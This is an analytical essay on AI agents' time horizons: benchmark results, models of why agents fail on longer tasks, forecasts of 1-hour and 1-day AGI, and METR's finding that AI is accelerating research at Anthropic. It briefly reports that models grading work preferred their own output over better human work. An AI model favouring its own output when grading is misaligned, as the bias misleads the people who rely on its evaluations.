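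A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor on the analysis of a data centre.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. This is a problem for Naam's comparison, which uses that kind of index to predict horizons. Two models with the same index score can evidently differ a lot in how useful they are to an employer. The 11 October tasks are a small sample from one organisation, though, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

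Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a concern for companies that use models to grade other models' work, and a good reason for Epoch AI to keep grading by hand, even though it is slow.

A model can average 82% without fully completing any task because completing a task means meeting every requirement. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would meet them all 54% of the time. In practice, mistakes tend to occur together, which makes complete successes somewhat more common than this. Even so, a model can improve steadily for a long time before it produces any finished work, so its progress can look very sudden to an employer.

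A larger test, AA-Briefcase from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows the same pattern. Its 91 tasks come from projects that last several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed whole files or returned unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

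### Which tasks enter the count

Ordinary benchmarks rarely include work like this. Lee points out that the goal of a task at work may change, that what needs doing may be unclear at the start, and that colleagues can disagree about whether the result is any good. A benchmark designer has to remove most of these complications before a program can score the task.

Workplace data have the opposite problem, because companies stop counting tasks once AI has taken them over. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team has stopped holding them. When researchers no longer need to ask a colleague a question, nobody records it as a task on which AI beat a person.

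Fable 5.1 made an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from Epoch AI's test, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they had kept the task, they might not have found in November that every model fell short on every task.

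## Why do AI systems fail more often on longer tasks?

METR's curve for GPT-5 falls from a 66% success rate on one-hour software tasks to 27% on eight-hour ones. Office tasks and freelance projects show little or no decline, so the question mainly concerns software and AI research. Even there, the decline doesn't always appear. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs with prices attached, although price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. METR mentions this result in a note on the limits of time horizons but has no explanation for it.

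### A constant chance of failure per minute

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), turned this into a formula. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

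success = exp(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate per minute. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is METR's 50% horizon, and it equals ln 2 / λ.

The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice and finish a two-day task. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. In this model, doubling the length of a task always squares the chance of success.

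If a task is a chain of steps and one failed step ruins the whole task, the failure rate should be constant. A constant rate fit METR's early data well, which Ord took as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes, since an agent that noticed and fixed its errors would complete more of the long tasks.

Because the formula has only one unknown, it also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with the first figures METR published for four models. Ord quotes both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo quotes both for GPT-5.

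| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Published 80% horizon | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 min | 280 min | 63 min | 0.07 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise. The later figures of 56 and about 20 minutes give a ratio of 0.36, slightly above the prediction. The results for newer models are much further from it. The prediction implies that Opus 4.5 could do 93-minute tasks four times out of five, but its published figure was 27 minutes.

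METR's curve has a different shape from Ord's, but that can't explain the shortfall. In Ord's model, the odds of failure are exp(λt) − 1, which always more than double when the task length t doubles. In METR's formula, doubling the length multiplies the odds by 2^s, where s is the steepness. If Ord were right, METR's fits should therefore give an s of at least 1, and so a ratio of at least a quarter, allowing for chance variation. GPT-5's ratio implies an s of about 0.8, and Opus 4.5's about 0.6.

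Chance and the details of the fit matter more. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data with slightly different rules and got a steepness of 1.11 for GPT-5. That gives a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's prediction. The steepness for Opus 4.5 was still below 1. It is therefore doubtful that Ord's model fails for GPT-5. The claim that it fails for Opus 4.5 is better supported, but a single AI system's 80% horizon is a noisy basis for judging a theory.

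### Falling risk or unequal tasks?

Ord himself has given up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton refitted the data with the next simplest formula in survival analysis, the Weibull curve:

success = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the scale, and k determines whether the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI models, all significantly below 1. A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is between the published ratios for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. This evidence persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that an agent's risk of failing falls as it gets further into a task.

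If that is right, most of the risk of failure comes early in a task. An agent that has worked for an hour has probably understood the instructions and found a workable approach, and it may also be correcting some of its mistakes.

But the curve can also fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 36 minutes on half of all tasks and 21 hours on the other half, and that the risk is constant within each task. Its average success rate then gives a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the same as GPT-5's published figures. Nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind, so the risk seems to fall with length even though it is constant within each task.

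The same example suggests why the 80% horizon hardly moved between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. If the next model never failed on the easy half and was no better on the hard half, its 80% horizon would rise only to about 27 minutes, while its 50% horizon would have no limit. Opus 4.5's published 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The match is partly luck, because the two equal groups are invented, but in general an agent's 80% horizon depends mostly on the tasks it finds hard, so progress on easier tasks raises it little. Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because a lower k would have explained its figures perfectly, but Hamilton's fit gave it an ordinary k. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain this, and so could noise.

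Ord had mentioned the problem of unequal tasks in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with a steepness of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant risk. So no measurement of the curve alone, however precise, can show that the risk falls within a task or rule out that it rises.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two separate attempts both succeed is

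exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−2λt)

which is also the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same rate. This works however much the rates differ between tasks, provided that long tasks aren't harder per minute than short ones. So the length at which an agent succeeds twice running half the time should be exactly half its ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if the risk falls during a task, and more than half if the risk rises.

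In METR's data it is generally more than half. Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models are 76% of the ordinary horizon on METR's original task suite and 70% on the newer one. None of his main analyses showed a clearly falling risk for any model. On the original suite, all five of the strongest models showed a rising risk. The evidence for a rising risk is weaker on the newer suite. Three of five models showed one when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches of runs, and none of ten did when he used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

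The result doesn't prove that agents get worse as they go. Zhao points out that it could also mean that difficulty for an AI rises faster than the time a person needs. An agent's attempts could also share a cause of failure unrelated to the task, such as a fault in the testing software, which would make their results agree more than they should. To settle this, Zhao suggests testing agents on the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task, and inserting errors on purpose. This would show whether an agent recovers from a mistake and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

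People may recover from mistakes better than AI systems do. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so under a constant risk of failure, only 0.4% of their attempts at 12-hour tasks should have succeeded. (Ord's paper gives about 6%, which is the figure for six-hour tasks.) Their actual success rate was above 20%. However, the testers differed in skill and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the same averaging problem affects the human curve, probably more strongly.

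### Slips and missing skills

Ord's formula can also hold if agents never make random slips. Suppose that every minute of human work has the same small chance of containing a step that the agent can't do at all. The share of tasks it completes then falls with length in exactly the same way, but retrying a failed task doesn't help, because the agent will get stuck at the same step.

The two mechanisms predict very different results from repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on a task because of random slips, six attempts would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. In METR's data, all attempts had the same outcome in 83% of the cases that Nguyen and Fithian examined. Something about the particular task therefore explains most failures better than random slips do.

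This seems to conflict with METR's own early view. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents struggle to string together long sequences of actions more than they lack the skills for single steps. Both may be true if keeping track of a long sequence is itself a skill that some tasks require more than others. METR was also describing older models. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model and 32 by a later one, and found that models had become much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed.

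A sixth of the cases were mixed, so random errors still matter, especially to anyone who needs very high reliability. But accumulating errors alone don't explain why one eight-hour task is easy for an agent and another is impossible.

### Judgement without quick feedback

One difference between such tasks is whether the agent can tell how well it is doing. In the same reading of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to search for the information it needs. This was a qualitative observation from early 2025, but later experiments have supported it. For example, when *TasteVal* hid the scoring on four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half.

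The way models are trained is a likely reason. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a reliable way to tell success from failure. Programs can run code or check a proof within seconds, but they can't determine whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may not know for a year.

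The pattern of progress fits this. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without access to outside tools, but had too little early data to be sure. Epoch AI cautions that there may not have been the same acceleration on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a good test is hard because the test must be difficult for current models for the right reasons, and its designer may not learn whether it works until stronger models have taken it. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

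Models fell short of people at scoring the arguments. The result for test design is less clear. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would want to use, but that is a guess about what the bar means. Either way, models have improved at test design but remain far from the near-perfect scores they get on difficult mathematics.

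Two tasks are also limited evidence for a claim about judgement in general. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. People have to score the work, and they disagree, especially about philosophy. If two human experts often give the same argument different scores, a model that scores slightly below them may be making mistakes or may just have different tastes.

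Slow feedback probably contributes to failure on long tasks, which involve more decisions that nobody checks at the time. For example, GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI went wrong because the model set the output limit too low and nothing stopped it from continuing.

There are two problems with treating this as the whole explanation. First, agents do well at a lot of work that no program can grade. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons, and OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at communication than at inference code, even though inference code is much easier to test automatically. Perhaps a model can learn to write a good brief from the many existing examples, but few people have written down why they chose one research direction over another.

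Second, agents can fall behind even when feedback is quick and clear. The NanoGPT speedrun gives an exact score within minutes, yet Claude Opus 4.8 fell behind people who had been working on the same short program for months.

### Learning on the job

Those months suggest the remaining explanation, which is that people get better at a project by working on it, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Unless the surrounding software carries information over, the model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. This is Byrnes's objection from the first section, applied to long projects.

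The cost of always being a newcomer can be large. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 137 minutes, as GPT-5 did, and has to make ten fixes in a row like the one that took METR's contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5. If each one is an 81-minute task for it, the chance that all ten succeed is

2^(−810/137) = 1.7%

If the agent could learn the repository as a maintainer has, so that each fix became a 5-minute task, the chance would be 78%. This example is crude because it assumes that learning would cut an agent's risk as much as it cuts a person's time, and it ignores the risk of failing while learning. But it shows how an agent that is fairly good at single tasks could be nearly useless on a project made up of them, even if it doesn't get worse as the project goes on.

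Direct evidence on whether agents improve with experience is thinner than the evidence on error rates, and it doesn't all point the same way.

The clearest result on memory comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it kept only its notes and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. Astra had to discover each game's rules as it played, so current models can learn within a session, at least when the rules don't change and the models can consider everything relevant at once.

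The evidence from research tasks lasting several days is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agent that never changed course after its first 14 hours seems not to have learned from its results, but it is one agent on one project. In the *TasteVal* experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 kept its lead even though the experts had more than a normal working week to get to know the problem. If only the experts were learning on the job, they should have been catching up by the end. Either the model learned about as fast as they did, or a working week was too short for the difference to show.

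People's advantage seems to appear over months. The speedrun contestant took 70 hours to set his first record and 10 minutes to set his last. He is an extreme case, but agents are not expected to speed up nearly as much between attempts. He probably never wrote down much of what he had learned, such as which ideas had almost worked.

More memory could solve part of this. An agent that keeps good notes doesn't have to rediscover where a file is or which approaches have failed. Notes won't be enough if Byrnes is right that some knowledge has to be in the weights. The games show that better context management can help a lot in a small world with fixed rules. They provide little evidence about a job in which the important lesson might be that one client always changes his mind after the second draft.

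### What makes a task hard at a given length

Long tasks tend to have more of the features that AI systems struggle with, and this probably explains a large part of why length predicts failure on METR's suite. Short tasks can have these features too. METR attributes the very short time horizons for operating a computer by sight in 2025 partly to poor perception. It also reports that the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world.

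| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Fine visual detail | Finding and clicking the right control in an unfamiliar program |
| Physical action | Making coffee |
| No quick way to check the result | Designing a useful test of AI ability |
| Information that someone has to be asked for | An expense claim with an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve |
| Knowledge from earlier work on the project | A bug fix that takes a maintainer 5 minutes and a newcomer 81 |
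| Many details that all have to be right | A legal opinion, which one invented citation makes worthless |
| A product other than text or code | A 3D model of an engagement ring |

One task can combine several of these difficulties. The expense claim also involves reading messy receipts and moving between programs, and a single wrong amount makes the whole claim wrong.

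## How many years separate current systems from 1-hour and 1-day AGI?

In 2023, Ngo guessed in the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. He called this a very rough figure and said that some careful case studies could probably persuade him to halve or double it.

An hour is 3.6 orders of magnitude longer than a second but only 1.8 longer than a minute, so the dates depend heavily on where systems stood in May 2023:

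| Level in May 2023 | 1-hour AGI | 1-day AGI (8 working hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| 1 minute | January 2026 | May 2027 |

Ngo started from 1-second AGI when he wrote that AI was six or seven years away from staying coherent over several days. But in the same post he wrote that 1-hour AGI was only a couple of years away, which is much closer to the date you get by starting from 1-minute AGI.

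Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, disagreed about the shape of the curve, expecting growth to start slowly and then speed up. He forecast 100 seconds for 2025, compared with Ngo's 25, and 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, for 2026. He expected 10,000 seconds less than a year after that. He thought that systems that were very good at 2,000-second tasks would need only a little more scaling and tuning to handle much longer ones, and that they would also speed up AI research by taking over large parts of it.

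This came from a disagreement about training. Kokotajlo believed developers could train AGI mostly on short tasks and fine-tune it a little on long ones. He thought other forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, expected AGI to need a lot of training on long tasks, and therefore about ten million times as much computation as he expected.

Ngo's guess about the rate was very accurate for software. An order of magnitude every 18 months is a doubling every 165 days, the same as METR measured on its original tasks for models since 2023, though it measured 131 days on its newer tasks. The 50% horizon reached an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The 80% horizon reached an hour a year later with Claude Opus 4.6, within weeks of the date predicted by counting forward from one minute. However, the rate hasn't been constant. Growth has been faster since 2024 than before,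 as Kokotajlo expected.

Kokotajlo's forecast of 2,000 seconds is harder to score, because he meant systems that can do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks of that length. Current models don't meet that standard, since they still miscount objects in a picture. But he also expected AI to be doing much of the work of AI research by then, and there is now some evidence that this is happening at one company.

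### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo also listed things that he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, and a few at which the best humans would still be better. He privately expected most of them by early 2025 but allowed extra time because other people might judge them more strictly. Four of them bear directly on task length:

| Prediction | Situation at the end of 2025 | Score |
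|---|---|---|
| AI beats any human on any computer task that takes a typical white-collar worker 10 minutes | The best system needed ten attempts per task to match students who were new to the software | Wrong |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, though not the most complex ones | Claude had built an entire chat app on its own | Mostly right |
| AI reviews papers better than most peer reviewers | No clear evidence | Undecided |
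| The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | The longest 50% software horizon was about 5 hours | Right |

The evidence for whole apps comes from Anthropic, which said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an app similar to Slack, the office chat program (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). A company's chosen demonstration doesn't show how often such attempts fail, but Ngo asked only whether AI could do it. The prediction was mostly right, though the demonstration covered building an app, not distributing it.

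Models are probably good at finding errors in a proof or a table, but a peer reviewer also has to judge whether the work matters. The closest measurement of that is METR's test of scoring philosophical arguments, on which even the models of late 2026 did worse than people.

Ngo also expected the best humans to remain ahead at producing new theorems and other scientific breakthroughs. That was a safe prediction for 2025, but in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His only clearly wrong prediction was about ordinary computer tasks, which take minutes. In this small sample, a task's length did not reliably predict when AI would learn to do it.

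### From minutes to a day at a steady rate

The usual way to estimate the remaining time is to take a current horizon and assume that it keeps doubling at a fixed rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks. One hour is 3.75 times as long, or 1.9 doublings away, and an 8-hour day is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings away. The table applies the same formula to other starting points. On METR's original tasks, the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months for models since 2024 and roughly every 7 months since 2019.

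| Current horizon | 1 hour, at 3.6 months | 1 hour, at 7 months | 8 hours, at 3.6 months | 8 hours, at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research tasks, 80%: 9 minutes | 10 months | 19 months | 21 months | 40 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80%: 16 minutes | 7 months | 13 months | 18 months | 34 months |
| Operating a computer, 50%: 20 minutes | 6 months | 11 months | 17 months | 32 months |
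| OpenAI's research tasks, 50%: 2.2 hours | Passed | Passed | 7 months | 13 months |
| METR's software tasks, 80%: 4 hours | Passed | Passed | 4 months | 7 months |

The months are counted from the date of each measurement, which was between spring and autumn 2026. Systems should therefore reach the 8-hour mark around the end of 2026 based on the bottom row, and in early 2030 based on the top row at the slower rate.

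Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes the current horizon of OpenAI's agents about eight times shorter, which adds three doublings, or 11 to 21 months. METR's long-run and recent doubling rates differ by a factor of two, which matters more for more distant targets.

A system with an 80% horizon of one hour wouldn't necessarily be a 1-hour AGI. For video, length barely predicts success, so there is no horizon to extrapolate.

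### OpenAI's own growth rate

All of these figures rely on a growth rate from METR's benchmark. OpenAI's workplace data are now detailed enough to estimate a growth rate separately, but the result depends on the success rate chosen.

At a 50% success rate, the time horizon of OpenAI's agents grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every 5 months. If that continued, they would reach a working day in the summer of 2027. At an 80% success rate, the horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes, doubling roughly every 20 months. At that rate, they would reach one hour in about three years and a working day in about eight.

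There is little evidence for the slower rate. Because of how the curve is fitted, a success rate three percentage points lower on October's longer tasks would have given a doubling time of 6 months instead of 20. Two months of data, with two groups of tasks in each, aren't enough to establish a rate this sensitive to small changes.

Naam also compares June with October and finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the trend on the METR chart. He accepts that exponential growth quickly makes up for a bad starting point, since even a hundredfold error is only about seven doublings. Seven doublings take a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, but more than a decade if it doubles every 20 months. His argument for long delays therefore depends mostly on the growth rate, for which his evidence is weaker.

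Workplace horizons also may not grow smoothly. The 80% horizon depends mainly on the kinds of task agents are worst at, so it may barely change while they improve at everything else, then jump when developers fix a weakness such as serving code.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve for software tasks is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that the first doubling from 16 minutes could be easy and the next few much harder. Nobody has shown that office or research tasks follow the same curve.

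### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main argument for faster progress is that AI now helps to build AI. METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

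METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

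METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. It found no significant obstacle to further gains in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas for algorithms, but it isn't confident about this because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

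Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling implies far more help from AI than it might seem. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

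Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the simple model that economists call Cobb-Douglas, then

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, the labour needed rises with the square of the research speed-up, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra assumes a speed-up of two to three times, which takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is surprisingly close, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Squaring the speed-up also makes the result very sensitive to its assumptions. A speed-up of 1.5 times instead of three would take only 2.25 times as much labour.

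If progress has doubled in speed, and time horizons follow it, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 1.8. OpenAI's 16-minute time horizon would then reach an hour in about 3 months and a day in about 9.

METR's published horizons neither confirm nor rule out such a change. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview the following spring, the 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes to 4 hours, doubling about every two months. But measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached about 20 minutes in February 2025, the doubling time is about 4 months. The apparent acceleration depends on the 80% figure for Opus 4.5, which was unusually low and came from the older task suite.

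### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra also wants much more concrete evidence to be public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

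The public part can be interpreted in more than one way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, by allowing for the one-off jump in ability that usually comes with a much larger training run, such as the one that produced Mythos.

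nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. If coding agents had doubled the rate again, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't.

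This would explain why the speed-up looks smaller when other developers are included. It also fits Google's report that its own research had not accelerated significantly end to end. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, but also that its models may have looked worse than they were because they were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Catching up is a weaker explanation for what METR saw inside the company. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part it could publish. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by it.

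Naam cites another possible cause, faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that this growth appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

Anthropic has moved towards METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up was less than twofold, and METR later calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the latest filing for its stock market listing that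 it has now crossed the threshold.

A speed-up is therefore likely, and AI is probably a substantial part of the cause, but a factor of 1.4 fits the public evidence about as well as a factor of two. The speed-up is also on well-specified tasks, which METR lists as a reason it may be overestimating the acceleration, though it notes that the index has sometimes underestimated real-world effects. AI systems passed the one-hour mark on well-specified software work some time ago. Faster progress there brings 1-hour AGI closer only if it carries over to video, design and errands that involve several programs, or if better AI researchers solve those problems.

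### What compounding would change

Kokotajlo's case for acceleration doesn't need progress to be twice as fast today. It needs each doubling to come a little sooner than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. Starting from 16 minutes:

| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 months | 7 months |
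| 8-hour day | 18 months | 15 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 46 months | 27 months |

In the last column, the doublings get so short that the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. This shows why two people can agree about the next year and disagree completely about the next three, though the infinite horizon isn't a literal forecast. Kokotajlo warned Ngo of this in 2023, saying their views wouldn't diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late".

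There is a reasonable argument that the time horizon should behave somewhat like this even without AI doing research, because long projects are easier to split than short tasks. A company can split a year-long project into many jobs of a week or two, but a programmer can't usefully split an hour of debugging among five people. An agent that could reliably do two-week jobs and keep good records could therefore make progress on much longer projects. The weak point is that splitting a project may require someone who understands all of it. The argument also applies little to the step from an hour to a day, because the parts of a day-long task are still closely connected.

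### Reinforcement learning, computing power and the S-curve

The source of the rapid growth since 2024 may be running out. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that companies got much of that growth by scaling up reinforcement learning, which had used only a small fraction of their computing power. If compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold a year and total compute grew 3.5-fold, reinforcement learning would go from 10% of the total to 100% in a little over two years, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

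The post's author expected the doubling time to return from about 3.5 months to 7 months in 2026 or 2027. Even after that slowdown, horizons would stay about ten times as long as they would have been without two years at the faster rate. Readers pointed out that the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

Evidence against that reading soon appeared. The 80% horizon rose from about an hour with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 4 hours with Mythos Preview in the spring. Mythos Preview is one large model and could be an exception, as Ord's point about its training run suggests, but there was no sign of a slowdown by May. The argument about reinforcement learning could still be right if the slowdown comes later.

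Total compute can't keep growing at its recent pace forever either. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect of slower growth. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and improving algorithms requires compute for experiments. Because compute and the horizon have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, and a 7-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an hour would then take a little over two years, and reaching a day would take almost six.

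The result depends on the model's explicit assumption that AI won't speed up its own development through better software alone. METR's report puts this assumption in doubt. If AI researchers can find better algorithms without a matching increase in experiments, slower compute growth would matter less.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge and colleagues question whether growth is exponential at all. They fit METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which rises ever faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off. Their model treats the abilities of base models and the gains from reasoning separately. It puts the first inflection point just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and predicts a second in the near future, with a plateau soon afterwards.

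The S-curve fit best by far of the three kinds of curve they compared within their own model. It also fit better than METR's exponential, but it has more adjustable parameters, and they concede that this comparison isn't rigorous. A bigger problem is that the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so data from before the inflection point are little help in predicting how high the plateau will be.

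A simple S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. If the 80% horizon had reached its inflection with Claude Opus 4.6, at about an hour, it would have leveled off at about two hours. Mythos Preview reached four hours within months. Ge and colleagues' model is more complicated than a simple S-curve, and the inflection could still be ahead, but a plateau in early 2026 is no longer possible. The 50% horizon is a weaker test of a plateau, because METR's tasks can't measure horizons much beyond 16 hours.

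In April, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures. It used a more demanding comparison, judging each candidate curve by how well it predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, so the effect could still fade. There is a sound case for an eventual slowdown, since computing budgets are finite, but little in the 2026 data suggests that it has begun.

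### What forecasters expect, and of what

Hardly anyone now forecasts t-AGI directly. The best-known current forecasts have different targets, some narrower than 1-day AGI and some far beyond it.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, uses three milestones. A leading company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. If it had a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at almost all tasks.

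The project used to forecast when the first of these would arrive by extrapolating time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered this requirement a huge weakness of the method, since it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

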